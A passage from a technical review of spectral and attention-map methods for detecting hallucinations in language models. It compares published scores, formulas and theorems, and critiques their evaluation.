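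The baselines did no better, however. Perplexity scored 0.532 with Llama 2-7B. An entropy measure based on the passage's most uncertain window of tokens scored 0.569, which is within the margin of error of the Hidden Score. (The perplexity and entropy results for Llama 3-8B match those for Llama 2-7B to two decimal places of a percentage in AUROC, accuracy and detection rate, probably because of a copying error.) EigenScore scored 0.590, but it needed 20 extra GPT-3 answers to each prompt and measured how much those answers disagreed, not whether the given passage was sound. The Attention Score, the log-determinant of the attention maps, did by far the best at 0.723.

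The Hidden Score did better when Sriramanan and colleagues tested one type of error at a time, again on balanced samples and with the best layer for each type.

| Error type | Passages | Hidden Score | Attention Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented things | 120 | 0.805 | 0.752 |
| Wrong entity | 374 | 0.679 | 0.646 |
| Unverifiable claim | 174 | 0.633 | 0.678 |
| Wrong relation | 50 | 0.587 | 0.643 |
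| Subjective claim | 182 | 0.563 | 0.671 |

The hidden-state score beat the Attention Score on invented things and wrong entities. The samples are small, but the difference between 0.805 and 0.563 is too large to be explained by chance alone. Errors that introduce a name or object that doesn't belong in the text may shift the hidden states more than biased opinions do.

A second dataset from the same project, in which a language model had edited errors into correct answers and the prompt contained the reference documents, gave the opposite result. On 250 pairs of original and edited answers, the Hidden Score with Llama 2-7B scored 0.514, no better than guessing, while perplexity scored 0.742 and windowed entropy 0.770. Part of the reason is probably that the two answers in a pair share a long prompt and most of their words, so their matrices are similar and most terms in the average hardly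 change. Perplexity and windowed entropy use token probabilities, which an out-of-place word affects directly.

On Manakul and colleagues' 1,908 hand-labelled sentences, Sriramanan and colleagues report only the Attention Score, which had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.800 with Llama 2. SelfCheckGPT, with Llama 2 as the checking model, scored 0.728, which is what guessing would give on these data. Sriramanan and colleagues acknowledge that SelfCheckGPT's score is far below its original results, which used GPT-3 as the checking model.

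### Reading another model's text

RAGTruth contains answers that several models wrote from supplied documents, with unsupported spans marked by hand. Sriramanan and colleagues used its news summaries to test a substitute model, running Llama 2-7B on its own summaries and those of four other models, including GPT-4. The paper does not give the number of summaries, but its percentages imply the counts below. Weighting the four substitute results by these counts reproduces the reported average of 0.572.

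| Writer of the summaries | Pairs | Perplexity | Hidden Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B (own states) | 221 | 0.537 | 0.541 |
| Mistral-7B | 193 | 0.521 | 0.537 |
| Llama 2-13B | 145 | 0.525 | 0.597 |
| Llama 2-70B | 101 | 0.570 | 0.593 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0.521 | 0.619 |

Sriramanan and colleagues' conclusion that the method works better on larger models is based on too little data. The GPT-4 figure comes from 27 pairs and has a standard error of about 0.08, so it is compatible with guessing. The gap between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 is not much larger than its standard error.

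In the table, Llama 2-7B separated good and bad summaries by other models at least as well as its own. This is convenient for anyone who wants to check a closed model. It also weakens the idea that the score picks up the uncertainty of the model that wrote the summary, because Llama's hidden states contain no trace of GPT-4's internal states. If the score carries information here, it comes from how Llama processes the text.

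### The claimed speedups

Sriramanan and colleagues report speedups of up to 45 and 450 times over other methods. Those figures are for the Attention Score, which took 0.22 seconds per passage over all 32 layers. EigenScore took about 444 times as long, and a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to mark errors took about 44 times as long. The Hidden Score is slower than the Attention Score because it needs a singular value decomposition at each layer. It was about 36 times as fast as EigenScore and 28 times as fast as SelfCheckGPT, but took 12 times as long as computing the entropy of the token probabilities. Computing the score at one chosen layer would take less time, since the timing covers all 32.

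### Matrix entropy and effective rank

The lengths of the hidden states drop out if each eigenvalue is divided by the sum of all of them. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested the Hidden Score alongside a measure of this kind, matrix entropy:

$$\text{ME} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j\log\frac{1}{p_j}, \qquad p_j = \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_m}$$

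The $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of the same Gram matrix. The shares $p_j$ add up to 1, so the formula takes their entropy as if they were probabilities. The entropy is 0 when all the states lie along one line, and reaches its maximum, $\log m$, when they are perpendicular to each other and equally long.

The exponential of this entropy is an effective rank. The version that Wang and colleagues applied to sampled answers uses the singular values instead of their squares, which gives weak directions more weight. For two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.9, the effective rank is 1.22 from the eigenvalues and 1.62 from the singular values.

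Matrix entropy discards overall length and nearly all information about the weakest directions. A direction with a millionth of the total contributes about 0.00001 to the entropy. The log-determinant adds the logarithms for all directions with equal weight, so shrinking that same direction by another factor of a thousand lowers the sum by 6.9. The two measures are therefore sensitive to opposite ends of the spectrum. A single token with a very long hidden state can distort the entropy by taking up most of the total, which pushes the effective rank towards 1 however the other tokens are arranged. The entropy formula has no constant to tune, but the user still has to choose the layer and decide whether a high or a low value counts as suspicious.

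Yeats and colleagues compared the Hidden Score and matrix entropy on simple templated answers, such as a statement of the product of 46 and 53, which Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct read by teacher forcing. They made answers wrong by changing the number. On multiplication, both scores reached an AUROC of 0.92 at the best layer for the largest errors. For the years of historical events, the Hidden Score reached 0.69 and matrix entropy 0.56, and for counting words in a sequence, both reached 0.53. With the three subjects mixed, the Hidden Score reached 0.57 and matrix entropy 0.56.

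Yeats and colleagues made another kind of bad answer by repeating the response several times with a different number each time. On these, matrix entropy had an AUROC of 1.00 and the Hidden Score 0.03, which means that matrix entropy ranked nearly every incoherent answer above the normal ones and the Hidden Score ranked nearly every one below them. The formulas suggest why. The states of a repeated sentence probably lie close to those of its first occurrence, so each repeated token adds only a small distance and lowers the Hidden Score's average. Matrix entropy is not an average over tokens, and its maximum rises as the text gets longer. "Spread" is therefore too loose a word for what these scores measure, since two reasonable definitions of it can rank the same texts in opposite orders.

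*EigenTrack* (2025) computes spectral summaries over a sliding window of hidden states and passes them to a small trained recurrent classifier, reaching AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.94. These figures are not comparable with the ones above, because the classifier learns how to combine the statistics.

### D-Score: counting strong directions

Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, reduce the spectrum to a whole number. They count the singular values that are not too far below the largest:

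$$D_\tau = \#\left\{i : \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_i}\le\tau\right\}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value and $\tau$ is a constant above 1. With $\tau = 2$, a direction counts if its singular value is at least half the largest. The invented pair of unit vectors shows how the three kinds of score behave.

| Score | Cosine 0.9 | Cosine 0.1 | Cosine 0.9, both lengths doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
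| Hidden Score | −0.83 | −0.01 | 0.56 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 1.22 | 1.99 | 1.22 |
| D-Score, $\tau = 2$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Like matrix entropy, the D-Score does not change when all lengths are scaled by the same factor. It also does not measure how far each singular value lies above or below the cut-off, so it depends heavily on $\tau$. At a cosine of 0.9, the two singular values differ by a factor of 4.4. With $\tau = 5$, both directions would count, and the score would be 2 in every column of the table. However, the program can stop at the first singular value below the cut-off without computing the rest.

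Raimondi and colleagues argue that a false claim can add directions to the hidden states. They treat the hidden states as the sum of a coherent part, which represents what the text asserts, and a conflict part, which represents the model's evidence against it. If the two parts are perpendicular, the conflict part is no stronger than the coherent one, and $q$ of its singular values lie above the cut-off, then the D-Score rises by at least $q$. This follows because the singular values of the sum are those of the two parts combined. The proof assumes that doubt about a claim takes the form of separate, strong directions, which is the step that most needs showing. The paper calls this assumption idealised, restricts its hypothesis to errors that the model could in some sense recognise, and notes that long or complex texts may also raise the D-Score.

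In their experiments the D-Score beat the Hidden Score with every model on both FAVA and the RAGTruth summaries.

| Data | Model | Hidden Score | D-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA | Llama 2-7B | 0.584 | 0.629 |
| FAVA | Vicuna-7B | 0.582 | 0.639 |
| FAVA | Llama 3-8B | 0.571 | 0.670 |
| RAGTruth | Llama 2-7B | 0.541 | 0.573 |
| RAGTruth | Vicuna-7B | 0.519 | 0.602 |
| RAGTruth | Llama 3-8B | 0.550 | 0.615 |

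The D-Score wins all six comparisons, which suggests a real difference, but the setup gives it an advantage. Its results use the best layer and a value of $\tau$ that the paper does not state, whereas the Hidden Score has only a layer to choose. For Llama 3-8B on FAVA, many neighbouring settings do about equally well, so the result is less likely to depend on a lucky choice. Raimondi and colleagues recommend fixing the layer, $\tau$ and the decision threshold on validation data before deployment.

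They also leave out the strongest competitor, the Attention Score in *LLM-Check*. On FAVA, it reached 0.723 with Llama 2-7B, 0.717 with Vicuna-7B and 0.682 with Llama 3-8B, all above the D-Score. It was lower than the D-Score only on Llama 2-7B's own RAGTruth summaries, where it scored 0.542.

Raimondi and colleagues tested whether the D-Score works best on errors that a model can detect. They prompted each model to identify which FAVA passages contained hallucinations, then dropped the hallucinated passages that the model had missed. For Llama 3-8B, the D-Score's AUROC rose from 0.670 to 0.725, and they infer that much of the remaining error comes from falsehoods the model does not detect. The other results hardly support this, since the AUROC rose by only 0.015 for Vicuna and did not rise for Llama 2. Dropping the hallucination-free passages that a model had wrongly flagged changed no AUROC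 by more than about 0.01.

### HIDE: dependence between prompt and answer

The scores so far treat the prompt and answer as a single set of vectors. HIDE, by Chatterjee and colleagues, measures the statistical dependence between the hidden states of the prompt and those of the answer. They propose that this dependence is weaker for hallucinated answers than for sound ones, so a low score suggests a hallucination.

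A keyword extractor picks up to 20 tokens from the prompt and equally many from the answer. If either text is shorter than that, the number $n$ falls to the length of the shorter one. HIDE takes the hidden states of these tokens at the middle layer and computes a similarity between every two prompt tokens and between every two answer tokens:

$$k(u,v) = \exp(-\gamma\lVert u-v\rVert^2)$$

This is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones, with $\gamma$ setting how quickly. The similarities fill two $n$ by $n$ matrices, $K_X$ for the prompt and $K_Y$ for the answer, with zeros on the diagonal. If $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, the score is

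$$\text{HIDE} = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[\operatorname{tr}(K_XK_Y) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top K_X\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top K_Y\mathbf{1})}{n^2} - \frac{2}{n}\mathbf{1}^\top K_XK_Y\mathbf{1}\right]$$

The formula adapts the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a standard measure of dependence that is zero for independent variables. The criterion requires paired observations, such as the height and weight of the same person, but HIDE selects prompt tokens and answer tokens separately, so they have no natural pairing. Chatterjee and colleagues also changed the denominators, because the usual unbiased estimate requires at least four pairs and many answers are too short to provide them.

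HIDE was tested on six Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets. When only an exact match with the reference answer counted as correct, its AUROC averaged 0.70 to 0.74 per model, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for EigenScore with five answers. HIDE had the higher average on three of the six models. With Llama 3-8B-Instruct, HIDE scored 0.808 on SQuAD and EigenScore scored 0.733, but on TriviaQA HIDE scored 0.603 and EigenScore 0.813. HIDE took about half as long as the methods that sample five answers.

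These are much better results than the Hidden Score or the D-Score achieved on FAVA, though on different data. But the hidden states may have little to do with them. Suppose that $\gamma$ is so small that every similarity is close to 1. The three terms in the bracket are then $n(n-1)$, $(n-1)^2$ and $-2(n-1)^2$, and the score becomes

$$\text{HIDE}\approx\frac{n-1}{n^2}$$

which depends only on the number of selected tokens. Chatterjee and colleagues print six example answers from Llama 3-8B with their selected tokens, and the approximation reproduces all six scores.

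| Answer | Matches reference | $n$ | $(n-1)/n^2$ | Printed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heath Ledger | Yes | 2 | 0.250 | 0.249 |
| The Nikkei | Yes | 4 | 0.188 | 0.187 |
| The University of California, Los Angeles | Yes | 6 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| Ross Bagdasarian, Sr. | No | 14 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| A sentence naming Jonathan Gilbert | No | 14 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| A sentence about people who are not citizens | No | 19 | 0.050 | 0.049 |

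(The Bagdasarian answer has 14 tokens because the model evidently went on writing after the name. The question was who stood behind the Chipmunks, and the reference answer, David Seville, was Bagdasarian's stage name.)

Other findings in the paper fit the same explanation. With the ordinary biased estimate of the criterion, which is exactly zero when all similarities are equal, no score exceeded 0.00000000003. The unbiased estimate would also be zero in that case, so the visible scores come from the altered denominators. Chatterjee and colleagues found that results barely changed across layers or when $\gamma$ varied between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-3}$. They interpreted this as robustness, but a score that does not depend on the hidden states would be just as stable.

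HIDE also needs a decision threshold. Chatterjee and colleagues used the correctness labels to find the best threshold for each model and question set. They recommend 0.12, the average of these thresholds, which ranged from 0.08 to 0.19. Under the approximation, a threshold of 0.12 accepts answers with two to seven selected tokens and flags all others. One-token answers score exactly 0 whatever their hidden states, so HIDE flags "Greece" as the setting of *Captain Corelli's Mandolin* although it is correct. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest using perplexity for one-token answers.

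## Log-determinants and Laplacian eigenvalues of attention maps

An attention map is lower-triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, which are each token's attention to itself. Any score computed from the eigenvalues of an unaltered map therefore summarizes only how much tokens attend to themselves. The clearest example is the Attention Score, which did better on FAVA than the Hidden Score or perplexity. Later methods alter the map before computing its eigenvalues, so that they reflect more of it.

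### The Attention Score

Sriramanan and colleagues take the log-determinant of each head's map in one layer, average over the heads and divide by the number of tokens. With $H$ heads and $m$ tokens, this gives

$$\text{Attention Score} = \frac{1}{Hm}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log a_{ii}^{(h)}$$

where $a_{ii}^{(h)}$ is the weight that token $i$ puts on itself in head $h$. The score is the mean logarithm of self-attention. Take one head and three tokens:

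$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.7 & 0.3 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.1 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries are 1, 0.3 and 0.3, with logarithms 0, −1.20 and −1.20. The logarithms add up to −2.41, or −0.80 per token. The Attention Score ran much faster than the Hidden Score because it uses only the diagonal entries.

Each row sums to 1, so the diagonal also determines how much total attention a token gives to earlier tokens, but not how that attention is divided among them. In the third row, the 0.7 off the diagonal could all go to the first token or be split evenly between the first two, and the score would still be −0.80. The smallest eigenvalues have the most influence on any log-determinant, and here they belong to the tokens that barely attend to themselves.

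The attention a token gives itself tends to shrink as a text goes on, because each new token has more tokens to divide its attention among. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, point out that a token in position $i$ gives itself $1/i$ if it attends evenly to everything available. A head that always attended evenly would score −3.64 on a text of 100 tokens and −5.91 on one of 1,000, so the score can fall with length even when the head's behavior doesn't change.

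### LapEigvals

Binkowski and colleagues suspected that hallucinations come with bottlenecks in the flow of information between tokens. Graph theory studies bottlenecks with the Laplacian, a matrix that subtracts a graph's table of edge weights from a diagonal matrix of degrees, where a node's degree is the total weight of its edges. Treating the attention map as the table of edge weights leaves a choice of degree. The attention a token gives always sums to 1, so using it would produce eigenvalues of 1 minus self-attention, which contain nothing new. Binkowski and colleagues use the attention a token receives, averaged over the tokens that are able to attend to it:

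$$d_i = \frac{1}{m-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{m}a_{ui}, \qquad L = D - A, \qquad \lambda_i = d_i - a_{ii}$$

Here $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the $d_i$. The Laplacian $L$ is still lower-triangular, so its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ are again on the diagonal. For the three-token map they are:

| Token | Average attention received | Self-attention | Laplacian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 + 0.7 + 0.6)/3 = 0.767 | 1 | −0.233 |
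| 2 | (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

A token's eigenvalue is positive when later tokens attend to it more, on average, than it attends to itself. The last token's eigenvalue is always 0, and the first token's is never positive because that token can attend only to itself.

Each of LapEigvals' eigenvalues describes a single token, and they have little in common with the eigenvalues of an ordinary, undirected graph. Those are never negative, and the second-smallest measures how close the graph is to splitting in two. LapEigvals' eigenvalues do not measure bottlenecks, although the idea of bottlenecks may have inspired the method.

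LapEigvals sorts the eigenvalues of each head, keeps the $k$ largest and concatenates them across all heads and layers. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so $k = 100$ gives 102,400 numbers per answer. Principal component analysis reduces these to 512, and a logistic regression trained on labelled answers combines them, which makes LapEigvals a supervised probe on spectral features. It needs texts of at least $k$ tokens, and a probe trained on one model cannot be used on another with a different number of heads or layers.

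### How much the Laplacian adds

Before training the probe, Binkowski and colleagues checked each head separately with a Mann–Whitney test, which measures whether values tend to be higher in one group than in another. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1-8B, the ten largest Laplacian eigenvalues differed significantly between hallucinated and correct answers in 91% of heads, and the log-determinant in 80%. (One caption gives the 80% as the result for plain attention eigenvalues, but the description of the test and the full table show that it belongs to the log-determinant.) The Laplacian eigenvalues differed significantly in a larger share of heads than the log-determinant for all 18 combinations of three models and six question sets.

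However, the test favours the Laplacian. It counts each of the ten eigenvalues as a separate example, so the Laplacian has ten times as many data points as the log-determinant, and they are not independent. Having more data points makes a difference of the same size more likely to count as significant. With thousands of answers, even a tiny difference can be significant, so the percentages are a poor measure of how well a head separates the two groups.

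The AUROCs are more informative. The table shows results for Llama 3.1-8B, with GPT-4o-mini judging which answers are correct.

| Method | Uses labels | CoQA | HaluEval | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Score | No | 0.493 | 0.589 | 0.556 | 0.538 | 0.532 | 0.541 |
| Probe on log-determinants | Yes | 0.769 | 0.827 | 0.793 | 0.748 | 0.842 | 0.814 |
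| Probe on attention eigenvalues | Yes | 0.782 | 0.819 | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.843 | 0.833 |
| LapEigvals | Yes | 0.830 | 0.874 | 0.827 | 0.791 | 0.889 | 0.829 |

LapEigvals beats the Attention Score by 0.25 to 0.36. Most of this gain comes from keeping the heads separate and learning a weight for each from labels. The probe on log-determinants (second row) does this with the same quantity as the Attention Score, and its AUROC is 0.24 higher on average over all 18 combinations. Replacing the log-determinants with Laplacian eigenvalues adds another 0.035, which may be a slight overestimate because Binkowski and colleagues tried five values of $k$ and reported the best, while the log-determinant has no such setting.

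The low results for the Attention Score itself are harder to interpret. Reading only the best layer raises them to between 0.53 and 0.64, still well short of the 0.72 that Sriramanan and colleagues reported on FAVA. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026), a follow-up from the group that reported the low results, gives AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.77 for the Attention Score over four models and seven datasets. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1-8B, the AUROC rose from 0.532 in the earlier paper to 0.678. The follow-up used a lower sampling temperature, but the earlier paper's results at that temperature were just as poor. The prompt and the judge model also changed, and neither paper explains the difference. Because the results of this fixed formula vary so much between two set-ups from the same group, it is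 hard to rely on without labelled examples to check it.

### Eigenvalues as attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention whatever its content. The usual measure of this, the sink score, is the average attention a token receives from itself and all later tokens. That is exactly the degree $d_i$ in LapEigvals, as Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz noticed, so

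$$\lambda_i = s_i - a_{ii}$$

where $s_i$ is the sink score. Each Laplacian eigenvalue is a token's sink score minus its self-attention.

Their method, SinkProbe, leaves out the subtraction and trains a logistic regression on the $k$ largest sink scores of each head. It had the highest AUROC in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, compared with six other detectors, including LapEigvals and two designed to detect unfaithfulness to supplied text. It beat LapEigvals in 26 of the 28, by about 0.02 on average, though in many cases the difference was smaller than the variation between the five rounds of cross-validation.

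Dropping the subtraction also changes which tokens' scores reach the probe. In the three-token map, the first token receives the most attention but has the lowest eigenvalue, because its self-attention is always 1. The same happens in real maps, where the largest sink is usually the marker that opens the text. LapEigvals keeps the largest eigenvalues, so it tends to omit this sink unless $k$ is close to the number of tokens, while SinkProbe ranks it first.

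The top sink alone is not enough, though. SinkProbe's AUROC rose markedly as $k$ went from 2 to 5, and the lower-ranked sinks were more often in the answer than the top one, especially on mathematics problems. Nearly all of the leading sinks were special markers, spaces, punctuation or formatting rather than the words that carry the claim. The probe also needs very few of its 6,720 features. When Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz penalised it for each feature it used, it kept 38 on the GSM8K mathematics problems and 204 on Natural Questions, both with Llama 3.2-3B.

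They argue that the Attention Score also depends on sinks. If tokens put most of their attention on a sink, they put less on themselves and the score falls, which fits their description of the original finding that hallucinated text scores lower. But the score falls just as far when tokens spread the same amount of attention over many others and no sink forms, so a low score doesn't show that there is a sink.

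A sink's effect on the model also depends on its value vector, since a head's output is a sum of value vectors weighted by attention. The opening marker often has a very short value vector, so it can receive most of a head's attention and add almost nothing to the output. The output norms also differed most between hallucinated and correct answers in the middle layers, where the probe's weights were large. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz treat this as a correlation and leave open whether sinks contribute to hallucinations. They did not test a fixed formula based on sink scores, so SinkProbe's results are evidence only about a trained classifier.

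### Limits on symmetric spectral summaries

Dahlem and colleagues ask what a spectral summary of attention can reveal in principle. They first divide each column of the map by the square root of the total attention that its token receives. They then split the resulting matrix $M$ into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part:

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^\top) + \tfrac{1}{2}(M - M^\top)$$

The transpose $M^\top$ reverses the direction of every connection. Their main theorem covers any measure that depends only on the singular values of $M$, or only on the eigenvalues of its symmetric part. Such a measure gives $M$ and $M^\top$ the same value, so it cannot detect the direction in which attention runs. The proof is short, because a matrix and its transpose have the same singular values and the same symmetric part. In their smallest example, one token attends to another in

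$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and the reverse holds in}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices have singular values 1 and 0. Two related results describe how much information is lost. First, if every measure that ignores transposition agrees on two matrices, the matrices are either equal or transposes of each other. Together, these measures therefore lose only direction, though any single one loses far more. Second, if a measure changes smoothly with its input, its values on $M$ and $M^\top$ differ by at most an amount proportional to the size of the antisymmetric part of $M$.

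The theorem holds for any square matrix and any measure of the stated kind, and it assumes nothing about hallucinations. It matters little in practice for the models that most detectors target. In a model that writes from left to right, the causal mask fixes the direction that these measures cannot detect. Every map is lower-triangular and its transpose is upper-triangular, so no two different maps can be transposes of each other. The whole map can also be recovered from its symmetric part by doubling the entries below the diagonal and setting those above it to zero.

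Dahlem and colleagues list LapEigvals among the methods that the theorem covers because, they say, it uses a symmetrised graph, but the equations that define LapEigvals include no symmetrisation. These equations give eigenvalues of −0.233, −0.1 and 0 for the three-token map and 0, 0.2 and 0.033 for its transpose, so LapEigvals can distinguish the two. The theorem's limit does apply to the Attention Score, since transposing a matrix does not change its diagonal.

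Their two other objections to LapEigvals are that it discards attention between different tokens and that it depends on length. The first is partly right. The eigenvalues record how much attention each token receives but not where it comes from. Suppose two four-token maps have the same first two rows and differ in the last two:

| | Third row | Fourth row |
|---|---|---|
| First map | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 |
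| Second map | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 |

In the first map, the third token attends mainly to the first token, and the fourth mainly to the second. In the second map, the third token attends equally to the first and second tokens. The two maps have the same diagonals and column totals, so the Attention Score, LapEigvals and SinkProbe cannot distinguish them.

Dahlem and colleagues argue that the sum of the degrees grows with the length of the text. That is true of plain column totals, which add up to the number of tokens. LapEigvals instead uses column averages, whose sum grows at most logarithmically with length. If every token spreads its attention evenly, the sum levels off at about 1.64. Length can still affect LapEigvals because the 100 largest of 1,000 eigenvalues will generally be higher than the 100 largest of 200.

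Dahlem and colleagues did not run LapEigvals, but one of their experiments bears on whether the routing it discards matters for detection. They compared real attention maps with randomised ones that preserved the total attention each token received. The second singular value of $M$, measured relative to the randomised maps, still separated hallucinated from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.80. The pattern of which tokens attend to which therefore seems to carry some useful information beyond how much attention each token receives. The experiment used small, old models such as GPT-2 and Pythia-160M.

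Their own measure, conductance, did not keep its signal in that test and fell to between 0.51 and 0.57. Conductance divides the tokens into two groups and compares the attention that crosses between them with the total attention of the smaller group, taking the division that gives the lowest ratio. A low value indicates a bottleneck, and a high one means that attention spreads widely. A classical inequality links conductance $\phi$ to the second singular value $\sigma_2$:

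$$\frac{\phi^2}{2} \le 1 - \sigma_2 \le 2\phi$$

Finding the exact minimum is infeasible for large graphs, so the experiments use an estimate. Dahlem and colleagues also prove that if attention is perfectly even, any division into earlier and later tokens has a conductance of at least 1/5, however long the text. Real attention is uneven, and about 18% of GPT-2's heads and about 80% of Flan-T5's decoder heads fall below 1/5. The threshold therefore helps characterize a model's architecture but does not identify false answers.

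Hallucinated answers had low conductance on HaluEval and high conductance on MedHallu, a set of medical questions. The features based on conductance and $\sigma_2$ reached AUROCs of up to 0.84 on HaluEval and 0.53 to 0.61 on TruthfulQA. These AUROCs were computed after controlling for answer length, using the labels to choose whether high or low values indicate hallucination.

Dahlem and colleagues also measured the size of the antisymmetric part relative to the whole matrix. In most settings its AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.63, and adding it to a probe on the other features raised the probe's AUROC by 0.012 on average. This quantity is the same for a matrix and its transpose, so the gain did not come from information about direction.

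### Free-Energy Signatures

Khazem (2026), in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, uses the whole spectrum where LapEigvals keeps only the largest eigenvalues. The method, called Free-Energy Signatures, averages a layer's maps over all heads, replaces each pair of opposite entries by their mean, and forms the ordinary Laplacian of the resulting undirected graph. For the three-token map, treated as the only head, this gives

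$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.65 & -0.35 & -0.30 \\ -0.35 & 0.40 & -0.05 \\ -0.30 & -0.05 & 0.35 \end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues 0, 0.42 and 0.98. They share nothing with LapEigvals' values for the same map except the zero. This matrix is no longer triangular, so a computer has to solve for the eigenvalues, and the work grows with the cube of the text's length. In return, the eigenvalues depend on who attends to whom, and they differ between the two four-token maps that the other methods confuse.

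Khazem then borrows formulas from physics, treating the eigenvalues as the energy levels of a system at inverse temperature $\beta$:

$$Z(\beta) = \sum_k e^{-\beta\lambda_k}, \qquad F(\beta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(\beta)$$

$Z$ is called the partition function and $F$ the free energy. At $\beta = 1$, the three eigenvalues above give $Z = 2.03$ and $F = -0.71$. When $\beta$ is small, all the eigenvalues count about equally, and the smallest count for more as $\beta$ grows. The method records the free energy, entropy and heat capacity at 20 values of $\beta$, along with 30 values of the spectral form factor, which describes how the eigenvalues are spaced. This gives 90 numbers per layer, or 2,880 for a model with 32 layers.

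A logistic regression on these numbers had a mean AUROC of 0.763 over six models and six datasets. Khazem's version of LapEigvals scored 0.698, and four graph statistics from earlier work by Valentin Noël scored 0.739. The comparison with LapEigvals is weak evidence because Khazem's version keeps ten eigenvalues per layer, while the original keeps up to 100 per head. The full set of features scores 0.763 in the main results but 0.798 in the tests that remove one component at a time, and this unexplained difference of 0.035 is larger than the 0.024 lead over Noël's statistics.

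The results on transfer between models are also puzzling. A probe trained on Llama 3-8B scored between 0.78 and 0.88 on five other models without retraining. On five of the six datasets, it averaged higher than probes trained on the models themselves, including 0.840 against 0.683 on the MATH-500 competition problems. Some of these models do not have 32 layers, so a probe that takes 2,880 numbers as input would need some adjustment, which Khazem does not describe. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found transfer much harder. Detectors trained on one model's raw hidden states scored 0.47 to 0.52 on another model, and simple features based on distances between tokens' hidden states reached 0.62 to 0.67.

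Khazem proves two theorems about the features. The first is that if two symmetric Laplacians differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in operator norm (the most that their difference can stretch any vector of length 1), their free energies differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and their form factors at time $t$ by at most $2t\varepsilon$. Small disturbances in attention therefore cannot change the free energy much. But the form factor always lies between 0 and 1, so at the largest time used, $t = 1000$, its bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0005. This bound also applies to the raw eigenvalues, while the method first rescales them to an average spacing of 1. The second theorem is that the partition function determines every eigenvalue if its exact value is known throughout an interval around $\beta = 0$. The method samples it at 20 points, which Khazem acknowledges are not enough for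 an exact reconstruction. Neither theorem implies that hallucinated answers have different spectra from correct ones.

The label-free version rests on a comparison with random matrices. Neighbouring eigenvalues of a large random symmetric matrix tend to keep their distance from each other, while independent random numbers often fall close together. Physicists measure this by dividing the smaller of two adjacent gaps by the larger. The average ratio is about 0.536 for random symmetric matrices and 0.386 for independent numbers. On HaluEval, Khazem found 0.52 for correct answers and 0.41 for hallucinated ones, averaged over the six models. The detector measures how far the form factor $g_\ell$ of each layer lies from the average curve $G_n$ for random symmetric matrices of the same size:

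$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\int_0^{2\pi}\bigl(g_\ell(t) - G_n(t)\bigr)^2\,dt$$

where $L$ is now the number of layers. Its mean AUROC was 0.71. On the four sets of factual questions, hallucinated answers had the larger $\mathcal{D}$, but on GSM8K and MATH-500 correct answers did. Khazem suggests that sound step-by-step reasoning produces more structured attention, an explanation that came after the result. Someone therefore has to find out for each kind of task which direction is suspicious, and that takes labelled examples. If the AUROC were 0.71 on all six datasets with the right sign for each, using the same sign throughout would reduce the average to 0.57. Khazem also warns that the spacing statistics become noisy for answers shorter than about 16 tokens, which includes many answers to factual questions.

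A third theorem gives a lower bound on the detector's AUROC. It assumes independent samples, a known sign and a score that cannot exceed $\mathcal{D}_{\max} = 2\pi$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\text{AUROC} \ge \frac{|\Delta|}{\mathcal{D}_{\max}} - \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the mean scores of hallucinated and correct answers, and $n$ is the size of the smaller group. Khazem reports values of 0.06 to 0.31 for the first term. Even with unlimited data, the theorem then guarantees an AUROC of no more than 0.31, which is worse than guessing. To guarantee anything better than guessing, the difference in means would have to exceed half of the score's possible range.

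## Attention statistics for unfaithfulness to supplied context

The attention scores described so far treat all tokens in a text alike. When the prompt contains a document that the answer should follow, a score can instead measure how strongly the answer's tokens attend to that document. Such a score is meant to detect unfaithfulness to the document, a narrower kind of error than falsehood.

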